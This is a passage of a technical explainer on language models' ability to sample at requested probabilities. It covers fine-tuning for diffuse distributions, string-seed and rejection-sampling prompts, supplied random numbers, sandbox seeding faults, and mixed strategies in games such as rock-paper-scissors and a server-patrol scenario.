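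Reward training can't fully explain the bias either. According to its developers' public description, the post-trained Mistral model learned from example answers, with no reward training based on human feedback. Yet its average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45, a larger increase than Llama's. OLMo 2 also got worse during the supervised stage, before any training on preferences or rewards.

Copying examples could narrow a model's choices in a different way. Each training prompt typically comes with one answer, and training makes that answer more probable. If the prompt asks for a random number and the example answer is 7, the model learns to say 7. The examples may also come from another assistant that already favors certain answers. And most instructions, such as a request for the capital of France, call for one particular answer, so a model may learn to commit to one in general. None of the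 comparisons tests these explanations separately.

Training on rewards and preferences seems to add to the bias. Among the post-trained models West and Potts tested, the Tulu version trained only to imitate examples chose numbers most evenly when giving one number at a time. In OLMo 2, the preference stage added about as much error as the supervised stage before it.

### Training for the right proportions

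If training can teach a model to favor one answer, it should also be able to teach it to vary its answers. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, did this with a small change to ordinary fine-tuning. Instead of one correct answer per prompt, they gave the model a whole set of answers with a target probability for each. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

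−(the sum of target probability × ln(model's probability) over all answers)

For a fair coin, a model that splits 90/10 between heads and tails has a loss of 1.20, and one that splits 50/50 has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. A model that always answered heads would have an infinite loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Base models are trained with the same type of loss, but here the targets include every answer that the model should sometimes give.

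The team tried it on three post-trained models: Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They adjusted the equivalent of less than 0.1% of the parameters, for at most 50 steps. They measured spread by unnormalized entropy, which has a maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, for numbers from 1 to 10. Llama 2's entropy rose from 1.07, equivalent to choosing evenly among about three numbers, to 2.29. The other two models reached 2.28 and 2.30.

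For baby names, the team trained the models on 200 names sampled from American birth records instead of listing every possible answer. After training, the number of different names Llama 2 gave in 1,000 calls rose from 129 to 490, compared with 714 in a real sample of that size. Most of the names the trained models gave were not in the training set, so the models had learned more than the list itself.

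This method needs examples or known probabilities. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) is about training models with only a score for each answer. Its simple demonstration was generating random numbers from 0 to 100 with a post-trained version of GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

They first tried PPO, a standard reward-training method, and gave every valid number the same reward. The model learned to produce valid numbers, but their distribution was still very uneven. This is what the odds formula predicts for equal rewards. A favorite number is reinforced more often because it comes up more often, but training also lowers its probability a little each time another number comes up, and on average these changes cancel.

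Hu's team then used a loss from generative flow networks, which trains the model to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. For example, if the model writes numbers digit by digit, and 4 and 42 have equal rewards, it should be as likely to stop after "4" as to add a "2" and then stop. The loss is the squared logarithm of any mismatch between the ratio of two answers' probabilities and the ratio of their rewards, so the model minimizes it by matching those ratios rather than by finding the highest-scoring answer.

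The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even distribution fell from 3.37 to 0.0000975. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.0001 by chance over the 512,000 numbers the researchers drew. So on this prompt, the trained model's numbers were as evenly distributed as those from a real random number generator. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning could have done the same here, since samples from an even distribution are easy to get. They use the example to illustrate a method meant for harder problems.

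*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, which is another way to make probabilities proportional to rewards. If A has a reward of 0.7 and B has a reward of 0.3, but the model gives A 90% of the time, A's scaled reward is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and B's is 0.3/0.1, or 3, so training favors B. When the model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, both scaled rewards equal 1 and training favors neither. If training treats the divisor as a fixed weight at each step, this method pushes the probabilities in the same direction as the loss used by Zhang and colleagues, with the rewards as the target proportions.

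The penalty for moving away from the starting model is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, so developers can use it to choose a compromise between the reward proportions and the model's earlier behavior. The rewards still have to be in the ratio developers want. If a scoring program gives two answers 0.9 and 0.8, the model will learn to choose the first about 53% of the time and the second about 47%, even if developers wanted a different split.

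### Do the gains carry over to new requests?

Hu's team tested their random-number model only on the prompt it was trained on. That could be enough for a developer who needs one fixed distribution, but a general assistant has to handle requests that no one anticipated.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence on this. They trained Llama 2 on numbers from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100, then tested it with new wordings and ranges. Its choices were close to even for ranges such as 1 to 45. For ranges that didn't start at 1, such as 154 to 204, its choices were still much more varied than before training.

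They then trained models on five of six kinds of request (names, African countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. Entropy rose substantially on the unseen task for all three models, but for countries and fruits, training on the task itself worked considerably better.

The most realistic test was a request for fictional biographies, which were not part of that training. The table shows how many of 1,000 biographies from Llama 2 had each detail. For the last column, the team trained a model on about 200 sets of biographical details with roughly balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces.

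| Detail | Before training | After training on the six other tasks | After training on balanced details |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name Evelyn | 284 | 11 | not among the five most common |
| Female | 966 | 762 | 487 |
| Born in 1985 | 764 | 211 | not among the five most common |

General training made the biographies far more varied but left clear biases, such as making three out of four people women. Removing those biases required examples with the desired proportions.

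West and Potts raise the possibility of an unavoidable trade-off between randomness and other abilities, because the models that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on the paper's randomness tasks. Zhang's results are some evidence against that, since the training didn't substantially change the models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general writing and reasoning. But these were small models from 2023 and 2024, and one benchmark could miss a loss of accuracy elsewhere.

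A more serious problem is that entropy rises whenever answers become more spread out, so a model could do well on these tests by learning to vary its answers whenever a prompt contains the word "random". It might then answer a request for 70/30 with a split close to 50/50. To show that training had taught the model to follow requested odds, researchers would need to train it on some percentages and test it on others, with new wordings and options.

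Jang and colleagues suggest training of this kind, with a loss that compares the model's probabilities with the distribution given in the instruction. They also suggest scoring answers in groups. When the request is for 70/30, a single B can't be right or wrong, but a group of 100 answers with no B is clearly wrong. They have not tried either idea.

Some distributions may also be harder for a model to produce than others. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) used an optimization program to search for prompts that make a model's next-token probabilities match a given target. Targets with very low or very high entropy were generally easier to match than those in between. A 70/30 split between two tokens has low entropy for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so this result gives little reason to think that a network can't produce it. An even choice among a hundred numbers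 has entropy closer to the middle range, where targets were generally harder to match.

### Training a network to use a random seed

All of these methods require someone to specify the proportions, directly or through rewards. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on problems designed so that randomizing was the best strategy. The input included a random seed, which the networks could use or ignore.

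With an ordinary loss, averaged over many problems, there is no benefit in using it. Imagine two problems and a network that can solve only one of them at a time. If it always solves the first, its losses are 0 and 1. If it uses the seed to choose which one to solve, its expected loss is 0.5 on each. The average is 0.5 either way. The team therefore used a loss that gives extra weight to the worst problems:

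(the average of [expected loss on each problem]^*q*)^(1/*q*)

With *q* = 1, this is the ordinary average. With *q* = 2, the fixed strategy scores 0.71 and the random one still scores 0.5. With *q* = 100, the fixed strategy scores 0.99, almost as bad as failing every time.

One task was to remember 20 items with too little memory to store them all. At *q* = 1, the network gave essentially the same answers whatever the seed. It began to randomize at a *q* of about 16. At *q* = 100, it stored different items with different seeds, so no item was always missing. With a majority vote over many seeds, it recalled almost everything. Networks also learned to randomize when coloring the points of a ring so that neighbors differed, and when searching a grid for treasure.

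Ordinary language-model training also averages its loss, but a model trained this way can still give varied answers. When the training text continues one way in 70% of cases and another way in 30%, the loss is lowest when the network gives the two continuations those probabilities, and the sampler then picks one at random. Von Oswald's result concerns randomness in the input, which a network has to learn to use.

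In the coloring task, a network with varying seeds did better than one with a single fixed seed, even when the team sampled from the fixed-seed network's output probabilities. This may be because the points' colors have to fit together, and drawing each point's color separately can't ensure that.

The method doesn't teach a network to produce frequencies that a user requests, and von Oswald and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. Training also takes a lot of computing, because each problem has to be run with several seeds. The grid search needed about ten, and so roughly ten times the computing of a single seed.

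## Can a model build a fair draw from its own text or from a supplied number?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change where the randomness in its answers comes from. They can have the model write text that varies from run to run, then work out its answer from that text by a fixed rule. They can also put a random number in the prompt, so the model only has to do the arithmetic.

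### Adding up a random string

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, proposed a short instruction of the first kind. It tells the model to generate a random string of characters and then manipulate the string to choose its answer. The prompt doesn't specify a rule, so the model has to come up with one. For a coin flip, a simple rule works like this:

1. Write a random string.
2. Replace each character with its number in ASCII, a standard code that computers use for letters, digits and symbols, and add up the numbers.
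3. Divide the sum by two and keep the remainder, which is 0 or 1.
4. Answer heads for 0 and tails for 1.

Sakana AI, the Japanese company where both researchers work, illustrates the method with the string xK9mQ3p. The codes are 120, 75, 57, 109, 81, 51 and 112. They add up to 605, which is odd, so the answer is tails. (The company's illustration gives the sum as 735. That is wrong, but 735 is odd too, so the answer happens to be the same.)

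The same rule works for more options if the model divides by a larger number. For a 70/30 choice, it can divide by 10 and let seven of the ten possible remainders mean A.

### Why biased characters can give a fair coin

The string doesn't have to be very random. Suppose each character has an odd code 60% of the time and an even code 40% of the time, independently of the others. If each even code scores +1 and each odd code scores −1, the product of the scores is +1 when the sum of the codes is even and −1 when it is odd.

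Each score averages 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. For independent characters, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so for ten characters it is (−0.2)^10, which is the same as 0.2^10. If *P* is the probability of an even sum, that average is also *P* − (1 − *P*), or 2*P* − 1. Therefore

*P* = ½(1 + 0.2^10) ≈ 0.50000005

A stronger bias takes a longer string to even out. The table shows how often the more common result would come up. The last column uses 45 characters because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote strings of about that length on average in Misaki and Akiba's experiments.

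| Odd/even split of each character | 1 character | 5 characters | 10 characters | 45 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 50.02% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 53.9% | 50.3% | 50.00% |
| 95/5 | 95% | 79.5% | 67.4% | 50.4% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version. Suppose there are *M* equally likely options, where *M* is a prime number, and the model divides the sum by *M*. Let *d_i* be the total variation distance between the *i*-th character's remainder and an even spread. The distance between the final answer's distribution and an even one is then at most

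½ × √(*M* − 1) × (2*d_1* × 2*d_2* × … × 2*d_n*)

If a coin's characters split 60/40, each *d_i* is 0.1 and the bound is ½ × 0.2^10, which equals the error calculated above. Each character with a distance below one half makes the bound smaller, so a long string can still work if a few of its characters never change.

This proof assumes that the characters are independent, but each character a model writes can depend on the earlier ones. As an extreme example, if the second half of the string repeated the first, every code would appear twice and the sum would always be even, however random the first half was. A second theorem in the paper allows this dependence, provided that no character becomes too predictable. But it requires a more complex rule, chosen at random from a suitable family of hash functions, which are formulas that scramble text into numbers.

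DeepSeek-R1 sometimes used a more elaborate rule. Misaki and Akiba had another model classify 600 of its responses for even targets and 600 for uneven ones. DeepSeek-R1 mostly added up the character codes for even targets, but often used a rolling hash for uneven ones. A rolling hash multiplies each code by a power of a base number that depends on the code's position, then adds the results. A plain sum gives 195 for both "ab" and "ba", while a rolling hash with a base of 31 gives 97 + 31 × 98, or 3,135, for "ab" and 98 + 31 × 97, or 3,105, for "ba".

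The dependence between characters in R1's actual strings was small. Across 5,000 strings, the researchers compared the joint distribution of neighboring characters' remainders with the distribution expected if the characters were independent. The distance between the two was about 0.016 for remainders after division by 2 and about 0.065 after division by 9. These figures are averages over all positions, so they could hide a problem at one position.

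If a model writes the same string in 90% of calls, the answer that string leads to will appear in at least 90% of calls, whatever rule turns strings into answers. A long string helps only because it gives the sampler more chances to pick a different character. If the most likely character has a probability of 80% at each of 24 positions, the string made up of those characters appears in about 0.5% of calls. If the probability is 99%, it appears in 79% of calls.

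### How close does the string method get?

Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025. For each task, they made 100 independent calls and measured the distance from the target, then averaged the results of ten such runs. The ordinary prompt also asked the models to reason before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference.

The table gives total variation distances for two of the five tasks. One is a choice between heads at 30% and tails at 70%. The other has nine options, eight at 8% each and one at 36%.

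| Model | 30/70, ordinary prompt | 30/70, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

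Always giving the most likely option would score 0.30 on the first task and 0.64 on the second, and several models scored roughly that with the ordinary prompt. The string improved every model's scores on both tasks. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write very long chains of thought, came about as close to the targets as a real random number generator.

With only 100 draws in each set, a model that comes "about as close" could still have a modest bias. A perfect 30/70 sampler would score about 0.037 on average by chance, and a 33/67 sampler would score about 0.044, so the two best scores could come from either. GPT-4o's 0.108 is too large to be chance, so its draws were still biased when it used the string.

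On a fair coin, the string cut DeepSeek-R1's distance from 0.252 to 0.063, but QwQ-32B's rose from 0.050 to 0.066. That rise could be chance, since the scores varied by about 0.05 from one set to the next. Misaki and Akiba still looked for a cause. They found that 947 of the 1,000 strings QwQ wrote for coin flips began with the digit 7, and that in 50 responses the model took a shortcut and used only the first character. In 45 of those 50, that character was 7, whose code is 55, an odd number, and the model answered tails in 43 of the 45. The shortcut shifted the overall split by only about two percentage points because the other responses used more of the string, but if every response had taken it, QwQ would have answered tails nearly every time.

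The researchers also gave DeepSeek-R1 between 2 and 64 options, labeled with random English words, and compared the string with other methods, including higher temperatures, up to 50 example draws, a history of earlier answers, and 50 paraphrases of the prompt with the options shuffled. The string did best throughout. Paraphrasing came second. It worked well for even targets, because shuffling can cancel a preference for a position in the list, but it did worse when one option was supposed to be chosen more often than the rest, because shuffling doesn't help the model calculate how to draw options at unequal rates.

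Drawing decimals remained difficult. The researchers measured the error with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of draws below it and the share expected below it. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.220 with the ordinary prompt and 0.187 with the string, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.09 with 100 draws. For the normal distribution, the string lowered the score from 0.129 to 0.108.

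Some small models did worse with the string, presumably because they made mistakes in the calculation or chose a poor rule. On a fair coin, the string made the error more than five times as large for the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although the 4-billion-parameter model had been close to fair without it. Error here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five tasks. Small models trained specifically to reason also benefited more consistently.

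A prompt only a few lines long worked about as well for DeepSeek-R1 as the detailed one. But Misaki and Akiba stress that the model has to write out the calculation, since reasoning models may otherwise make up a result without using the string.

### Why one made-up number is not enough

A closely related method failed. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample in its chain of thought by making up a number *u* between 0 and 1 and using it to pick an option. For a 70/30 choice, any *u* below 0.70 means A. The average distance over five tasks was 0.48, barely better than the 0.52 without any help.

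The researchers collected the values of *u* from 1,000 responses to see what went wrong. In the 70/30 task, every value fell between 0.23 and 0.65. The model applied the rule correctly in all 200 responses, but it answered A every time because no value reached 0.70. The standard deviation of *u* was 0.059, compared with 0.289 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The coin task failed in the same way. GPT-4o's answer matched its *u* in 99.5% of responses, but one side still came up 93.5% of the time. In two of the five-way tasks, though, a better random number would not have been enough, because the model's answer usually didn't match the number it had written. It matched *u* in only 37.5% of responses to the even task and 20% of responses to the one with targets of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

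Gu and colleagues gave models the code for a pseudo-random generator and asked them to choose a seed, then work through the code. The models favored certain seeds, so their answers were biased too.

GPT-4o provides the most direct comparison between success and failure. Its distance was 0.300 on a 70/30 choice with a single made-up number, and 0.108 on the mirror-image 30/70 task with a string. The two groups used different prompts, so other differences may have contributed, but the most likely explanation is the amount of randomness in the intermediate text. Choosing *u* is another request for one random number. If a model answers 42 in 78% of calls, as GPT-4o did, any rule that turns its number into heads or tails will give one side at least 78% of the time.

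A string spreads the same problem over dozens of characters, where a bias at any one of them does less harm. Misaki and Akiba varied the length for DeepSeek-R1 on the nine-option task, and the results fit this account fairly well:

| Requested length | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 0.446 | 0.222 | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.244 | 0.264 |

Eight characters were hardly better than no string at all, which scored 0.458, even though eight independent and mildly biased characters should have been plenty. Either the short strings were much more repetitive than the long ones, or the model often didn't use all of their characters, and the distances alone don't show which. The researchers attribute the worse results beyond 24 characters to mistakes in the longer calculations needed to add up the string.

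More reasoning also seemed to help. When Misaki and Akiba had another model, s1.1-32B, reason for longer before giving a random number from 0 to 127, its numbers became more evenly distributed. This may be because a longer chain of thought contains more sampled tokens, which gives runs more chances to diverge.

They favor a stronger claim, that models can produce "high-entropy strings through their internal reasoning process alone", without help from the sampler. As evidence, they had the model write 100 strings in a row at temperature 0 and found that the strings became harder to compress as the reasoning got longer. But text can be hard to compress without being random. A standard compression program can't distinguish the digits of π from random digits, yet they are the same every time anyone computes them. At temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same string, and the strings in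 this test could differ because each prompt listed the earlier ones. Without that list, independent calls at temperature 0 would give the same string and the same coin flip each time, apart from the effects of small computing differences.

### Rejection sampling in words

A third method gets part of its randomness from outside the model. It uses rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. A program proposes values from a distribution that is easy to sample, then keeps each value with a probability chosen so that the kept values follow the target distribution.

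Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, turned this into a prompt and called the method Verbalized Rejection Sampling. The prompt describes the target distribution and a fair coin, and gives the result of one flip of that coin, 0 or 1. The model explains its reasoning and then replies T to accept the value or F to reject it. The user keeps the accepted values.

Let *p* be the target probability of a 1 and *q* the probability that the program proposes one. The calculation starts with a constant *M*, the larger of *p*/*q* and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The acceptance probabilities are then

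for a 1: *p*/(*Mq*)

for a 0: (1 − *p*)/(*M*(1 − *q*))

If the target is 70% 1s and the proposals come from a fair coin, *M* is 1.4. The model should accept every 1 and about 43% of the 0s. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 500 1s and 214 0s survive, which is a 70/30 split. The method needs an average of *M* proposals per accepted value, which is 1.4 here. With a fair coin, that average is never more than two, whatever the target.

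Accepting 43% of the 0s is itself a random decision, of the kind that models usually get wrong, so Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement is counterintuitive. They found one anyway. For each whole-number target from 0% to 100%, they compared the share of 1s in the model's answers with the share requested. When Llama 3.1 70B answered directly, in 100 calls per target, it missed the target by about 19.6 percentage points on average. With Verbalized Rejection Sampling, it missed by 6.0 points. A perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points with 100 draws per target.

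The fair proposals account for part of this. If the target is 50/50, the model should accept everything, and all the randomness comes from the program. For other targets, a model that followed a fixed rule for accepting and rejecting could produce only all 0s, all 1s, or an even split. Choosing the best of these for each target would give an average distance of 0.125, half the 0.25 of a model that always gives the likelier answer directly. Llama's 0.060 is well below 0.125, so its decisions to accept or reject must also have varied, and in roughly the right proportions.

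The method also reduces the effect of errors in those decisions. If the model accepts 53% of the 0s in the 70/30 example instead of 43%, the final share of 0s is about 35% instead of 30%, so a ten-point error is roughly halved. This benefit mostly disappears for very uneven targets. With a 1% target, the model has to accept about 1% of the proposed rare values, and an error in that rate changes the final share by almost as much.

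Verbalized Rejection Sampling also reduced the effect of wording. Xiao and colleagues described the targets in four ways, giving the probability of a 1, the probability of a 0, or both in either order. When Llama answered directly, the average distance ranged from 0.124 to 0.251 depending on the description, and stating both probabilities worked better. With rejection sampling, it ranged from 0.053 to 0.076.

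Asking for more reasoning before a direct answer was less reliable. When the team varied the requested length from 0 to 500 words, Llama improved slightly, but two other models showed no consistent benefit, and some of their scores got worse. Longer text can vary more, but that doesn't help much if the model has no rule connecting the variation to its answer.

### Converting a supplied random number

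The standard sampling algorithm may fail because the model makes up the random number, so a user can supply the number and leave the rest to the model. Gu and colleagues put the target distribution and a random decimal between 0 and 1 in each prompt. In one example, the number was about 0.639 and the options were red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, so it answered purple. It checked this by multiplying 0.639 by 7, which gives about 4.5.

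A normal distribution takes more work because the model has to find the value below which the supplied fraction of the distribution lies. Given a mean of −23, a standard deviation of 1 and a supplied number of about 0.025, Qwen3-32B worked out that 2.5% of the distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, and answered −24.96.

The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen3 and calculated the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did. A probability below 0.05 counts as a failure.

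| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Digits 0 to 9 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | about 10^−232 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | about 10^−185 |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | about 10^−46 |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Models with at least 4 billion parameters passed for digits, and those with at least 8 billion passed for the normal distribution. Without a supplied number, the 8-billion and 32-billion models had failed badly on both. The four identical values of 0.23 would be expected if the models had all converted the same list of numbers correctly. The remaining error would then come from chance in the list itself.

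Larger models also handled uneven targets. Qwen3-32B closely matched target probabilities of 20% for left, 40% for right, 30% for up and 10% for down. Gemini 3 Pro could sample from a mixture of two normal distributions, which required first choosing one of the two and then drawing a value from it. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, from March 2026, reports that leading models can give a requested answer at a very low rate.

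A program that can generate a random number could usually choose the answer too, but it would need to know the options and their probabilities. If the program only supplies the number, the model can work these out. For example, a model can read a situation, decide that one action deserves a probability of 40%, and then use the supplied number to choose. In the RNA problem, models got the 40% right but failed at that last step.

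A supplied string can replace a supplied number. In Misaki and Akiba's tests, DeepSeek-R1 also came closer to its targets when each prompt contained a fresh random string. It did better still on uneven targets when it wrote the string itself. The supplied string was at least as random as anything the model could write, so the model perhaps did better because it chose strings that were easier to work with.

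### Running a generator by hand

Gu and colleagues also gave models a prompt containing a seed and the code for a complete pseudo-random generator. The models could not run the code, so they had to work through every step in their reasoning. Each call needed a different seed, such as the call's position in the series plus a constant.

The researchers compared the models' results with the real program's output. For digits, a result counted as correct only if it matched exactly. For decimals, the error had to be less than 0.01.

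| Model | Digits | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 92.3% |

This is accurate enough for many purposes. If 2.5% of the digits are wrong, the errors can move the distribution at most 0.025 from the real generator's. So once Qwen3-8B had a procedure and a seed, its obvious bias in picking digits almost disappeared.

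Normal distributions were harder because the program needed two random numbers for each draw. By the second number, the generator's internal state had become very large, and the models made mistakes multiplying numbers that large.

The procedure also needs something outside the model to supply a new seed for every call. That source could supply a random number instead, which the model could use with much less reasoning. If the seeds simply count upwards, the answers may have the right frequencies, but anyone who knows the code and the position of a call can work out its answer in advance.

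### When code tools return the same number

Many assistants can run code, but that does not always remove the need for these methods. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and told them they could use it for sampling. The models wrote suitable code with Python's function for random whole numbers, but the sandbox repeatedly produced the same result across independent calls.

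The code usually didn't set a seed. Python normally picks a new one in that case, so the fault was probably in the environment. Gu and colleagues suggest that the sandbox may have fixed the seed at the start of each run. The sandbox also kept nothing between calls, so every call would have started at the same point in the same sequence. In a single long session, the numbers would have looked random, and a user could have missed the problem.

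The researchers then told the models to seed the generator differently on each run, for example with the current time. Gemini 3 Pro reliably added the necessary line of code, and its samples matched the target. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left it out, and their samples matched less well, to varying degrees. The time is an imperfect seed because calls that run almost simultaneously can tend to produce the same numbers.

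Models can also call tools incorrectly. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 functions for generating random numbers and strings, and it often got their names or inputs wrong. They tested it on 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request to name a horse, and counted how many of eight answers to each prompt were meaningfully different. The average was 4.70 with an ordinary prompt, 5.72 with the tools, 6.00 with a supplied string and 6.19 when the model wrote its own string. These scores measure variety, not agreement with a target distribution. A model with more practice at using tools might do better with them.

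Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls. Each call would continue the random sequence where the last one stopped, and the model would not have to choose a seed or write code.

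## Can models play mixed strategies in games?

A sampling tool helps only if the model decides to use it. Most of the prompts described so far included a request for a random answer and the probabilities to use. A game prompt usually includes neither. The model has to notice that an opponent can exploit predictable play, work out how often to make each move, and then make the moves at those rates. It can succeed at any one of these steps and fail at the others.

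### Why unpredictable play pays

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player randomly chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and each win takes one point from the loser. An opponent who knows this can always play paper, winning 50% of rounds and losing 20%, for an average gain of 0.3 points a round. If the player instead randomly chooses each move a third of the time, every reply wins as often as it loses, so no opponent can gain on average.

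A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose each move with probability one third, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

Total variation distance roughly measures how much a player can lose by being predictable. If a player's probabilities are a distance *d* from equal thirds, an opponent who knows them can gain between *d* and 2*d* points a round on average. The 50/30/20 player is at a distance of 0.17 and can lose an average of 0.3 points a round. Someone who always plays rock is at the maximum distance, 0.67, and can lose one point every round.

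Uneven payoffs shift the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors away from a third each. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a version in which rock earns 4 points against scissors, 2 against rock and 1 against paper, and the equilibrium is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Against that mix, rock averages 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 points, no more than any other move. If a model played the textbook mix of a third each, an opponent who always played rock would average 2.33.

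Researchers can test the calculation alone by asking the model to write down its probabilities. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does this with newly generated payoff tables, which a model can't have memorized. The score is 1 minus exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best replies. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so a score of 1 means that the model found the right probabilities, though the test doesn't require it to make a move.

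### Stating the equilibrium, then playing rock

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors requires almost no calculation, because the solution is in many textbooks. In Alonso Silva's *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), a model explained that players should mix their moves so that neither can gain by deviating. But when asked to play, it chose scissors 48.4% of the time. An opponent who knew how often the model chose each move could gain an average of at least 0.15 points a round, however the model split its other choices between rock and paper.

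Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, tested 20 models, each in 100 independent calls at temperature 1. The prompt told the model to reason about the Nash equilibrium and then choose a move. All 20 correctly stated that each move should have a probability of one third, but their moves were a different matter:

| Model | Distance from equal thirds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.107 |
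| GPT-4o | 0.163 |
| o1 | 0.203 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.397 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 |
| o3-mini | 0.647 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.667 |

A fair sampler would average about 0.06 with 100 draws. Qwen 2.5 Max made the same move every time. The reasoning models did no better as a group, and o3-mini was one of the worst.

The models usually favored rock, and eleven preferred it in all six orders of the three words. This preference doesn't seem to come from simply repeating common words, since paper appears more than twice as often as rock in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. When Guo and colleagues replaced the three names with meaningless ten-letter strings, the choices were still uneven.

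GPT-4.5 tended to choose whatever beat the first move listed in the prompt. When rock came first, it played paper about 70% of the time, and when scissors came first, it played rock about 75% of the time. The researchers concluded from its replies that it was treating the first option as the opponent's likely move. That is a form of strategic reasoning, but an opponent who knows about the habit can exploit it by playing scissors whenever rock comes first.

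This experiment doesn't show exactly where the models went wrong. The prompt asked for a choice based on the model's reasoning and did not explicitly say to randomize. A model that always played rock may have tried to pick each move with equal probability and failed, or it may never have tried.

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had instances of GPT-4o mini play each other at rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that the outputs were "not very stochastic". This may not show in the scores, because two models that always play rock tie every round and average zero points each, as two perfect randomizers would.

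### A patrol that an attacker can avoid

In their server-patrol prompt, Gu and colleagues ask for equal inspection and give the reason, that an attacker can adapt, so the model only has to make the draw.

The attacker watches the inspections and then attacks one server, and the attack fails if the agent inspects that server. The best target is the server that the agent inspects least often, so the attacker succeeds with probability

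1 − (the smallest of the four inspection probabilities)

If a patrol inspects every server equally often, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate possible when the patrol checks one server at a time. Gu's team calculated success rates of 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These rates assume a hypothetical attacker who already knows the agent's habits and targets the server that was inspected least in the sample. Under those assumptions, even a fair patrol would have an attack rate of about 77%. But an attacker could learn the agent's habits quickly. A fair patrol would skip any given server for 20 inspections in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so an attacker who saw 20 inspections and none of server A would have good reason to attack it.

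### A prize that should not change the odds

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game in which the right odds are harder to guess. It is a version of matching pennies, where one player, Row, wants the two choices to match and the other, Column, wants them to differ. With one set of prizes, the game looks like this, with Row's earnings first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
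|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Row should play Top half the time, even though the $800 prize makes Top look attractive. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns 100*p* + 200(1 − *p*) from Left and 200*p* + 100(1 − *p*) from Right. If either amount is larger, Column can exploit Row by always choosing that side. The amounts are equal only when *p* is one half, and the size of Row's own prize doesn't affect them.

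The prize changes Column's odds instead. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns 800*q* + 100(1 − *q*) from Top and 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*) from Bottom. The two payoffs are equal when *q* is 1/8. With a large prize of $400, Column should play Left a quarter of the time, and with $200, half the time.

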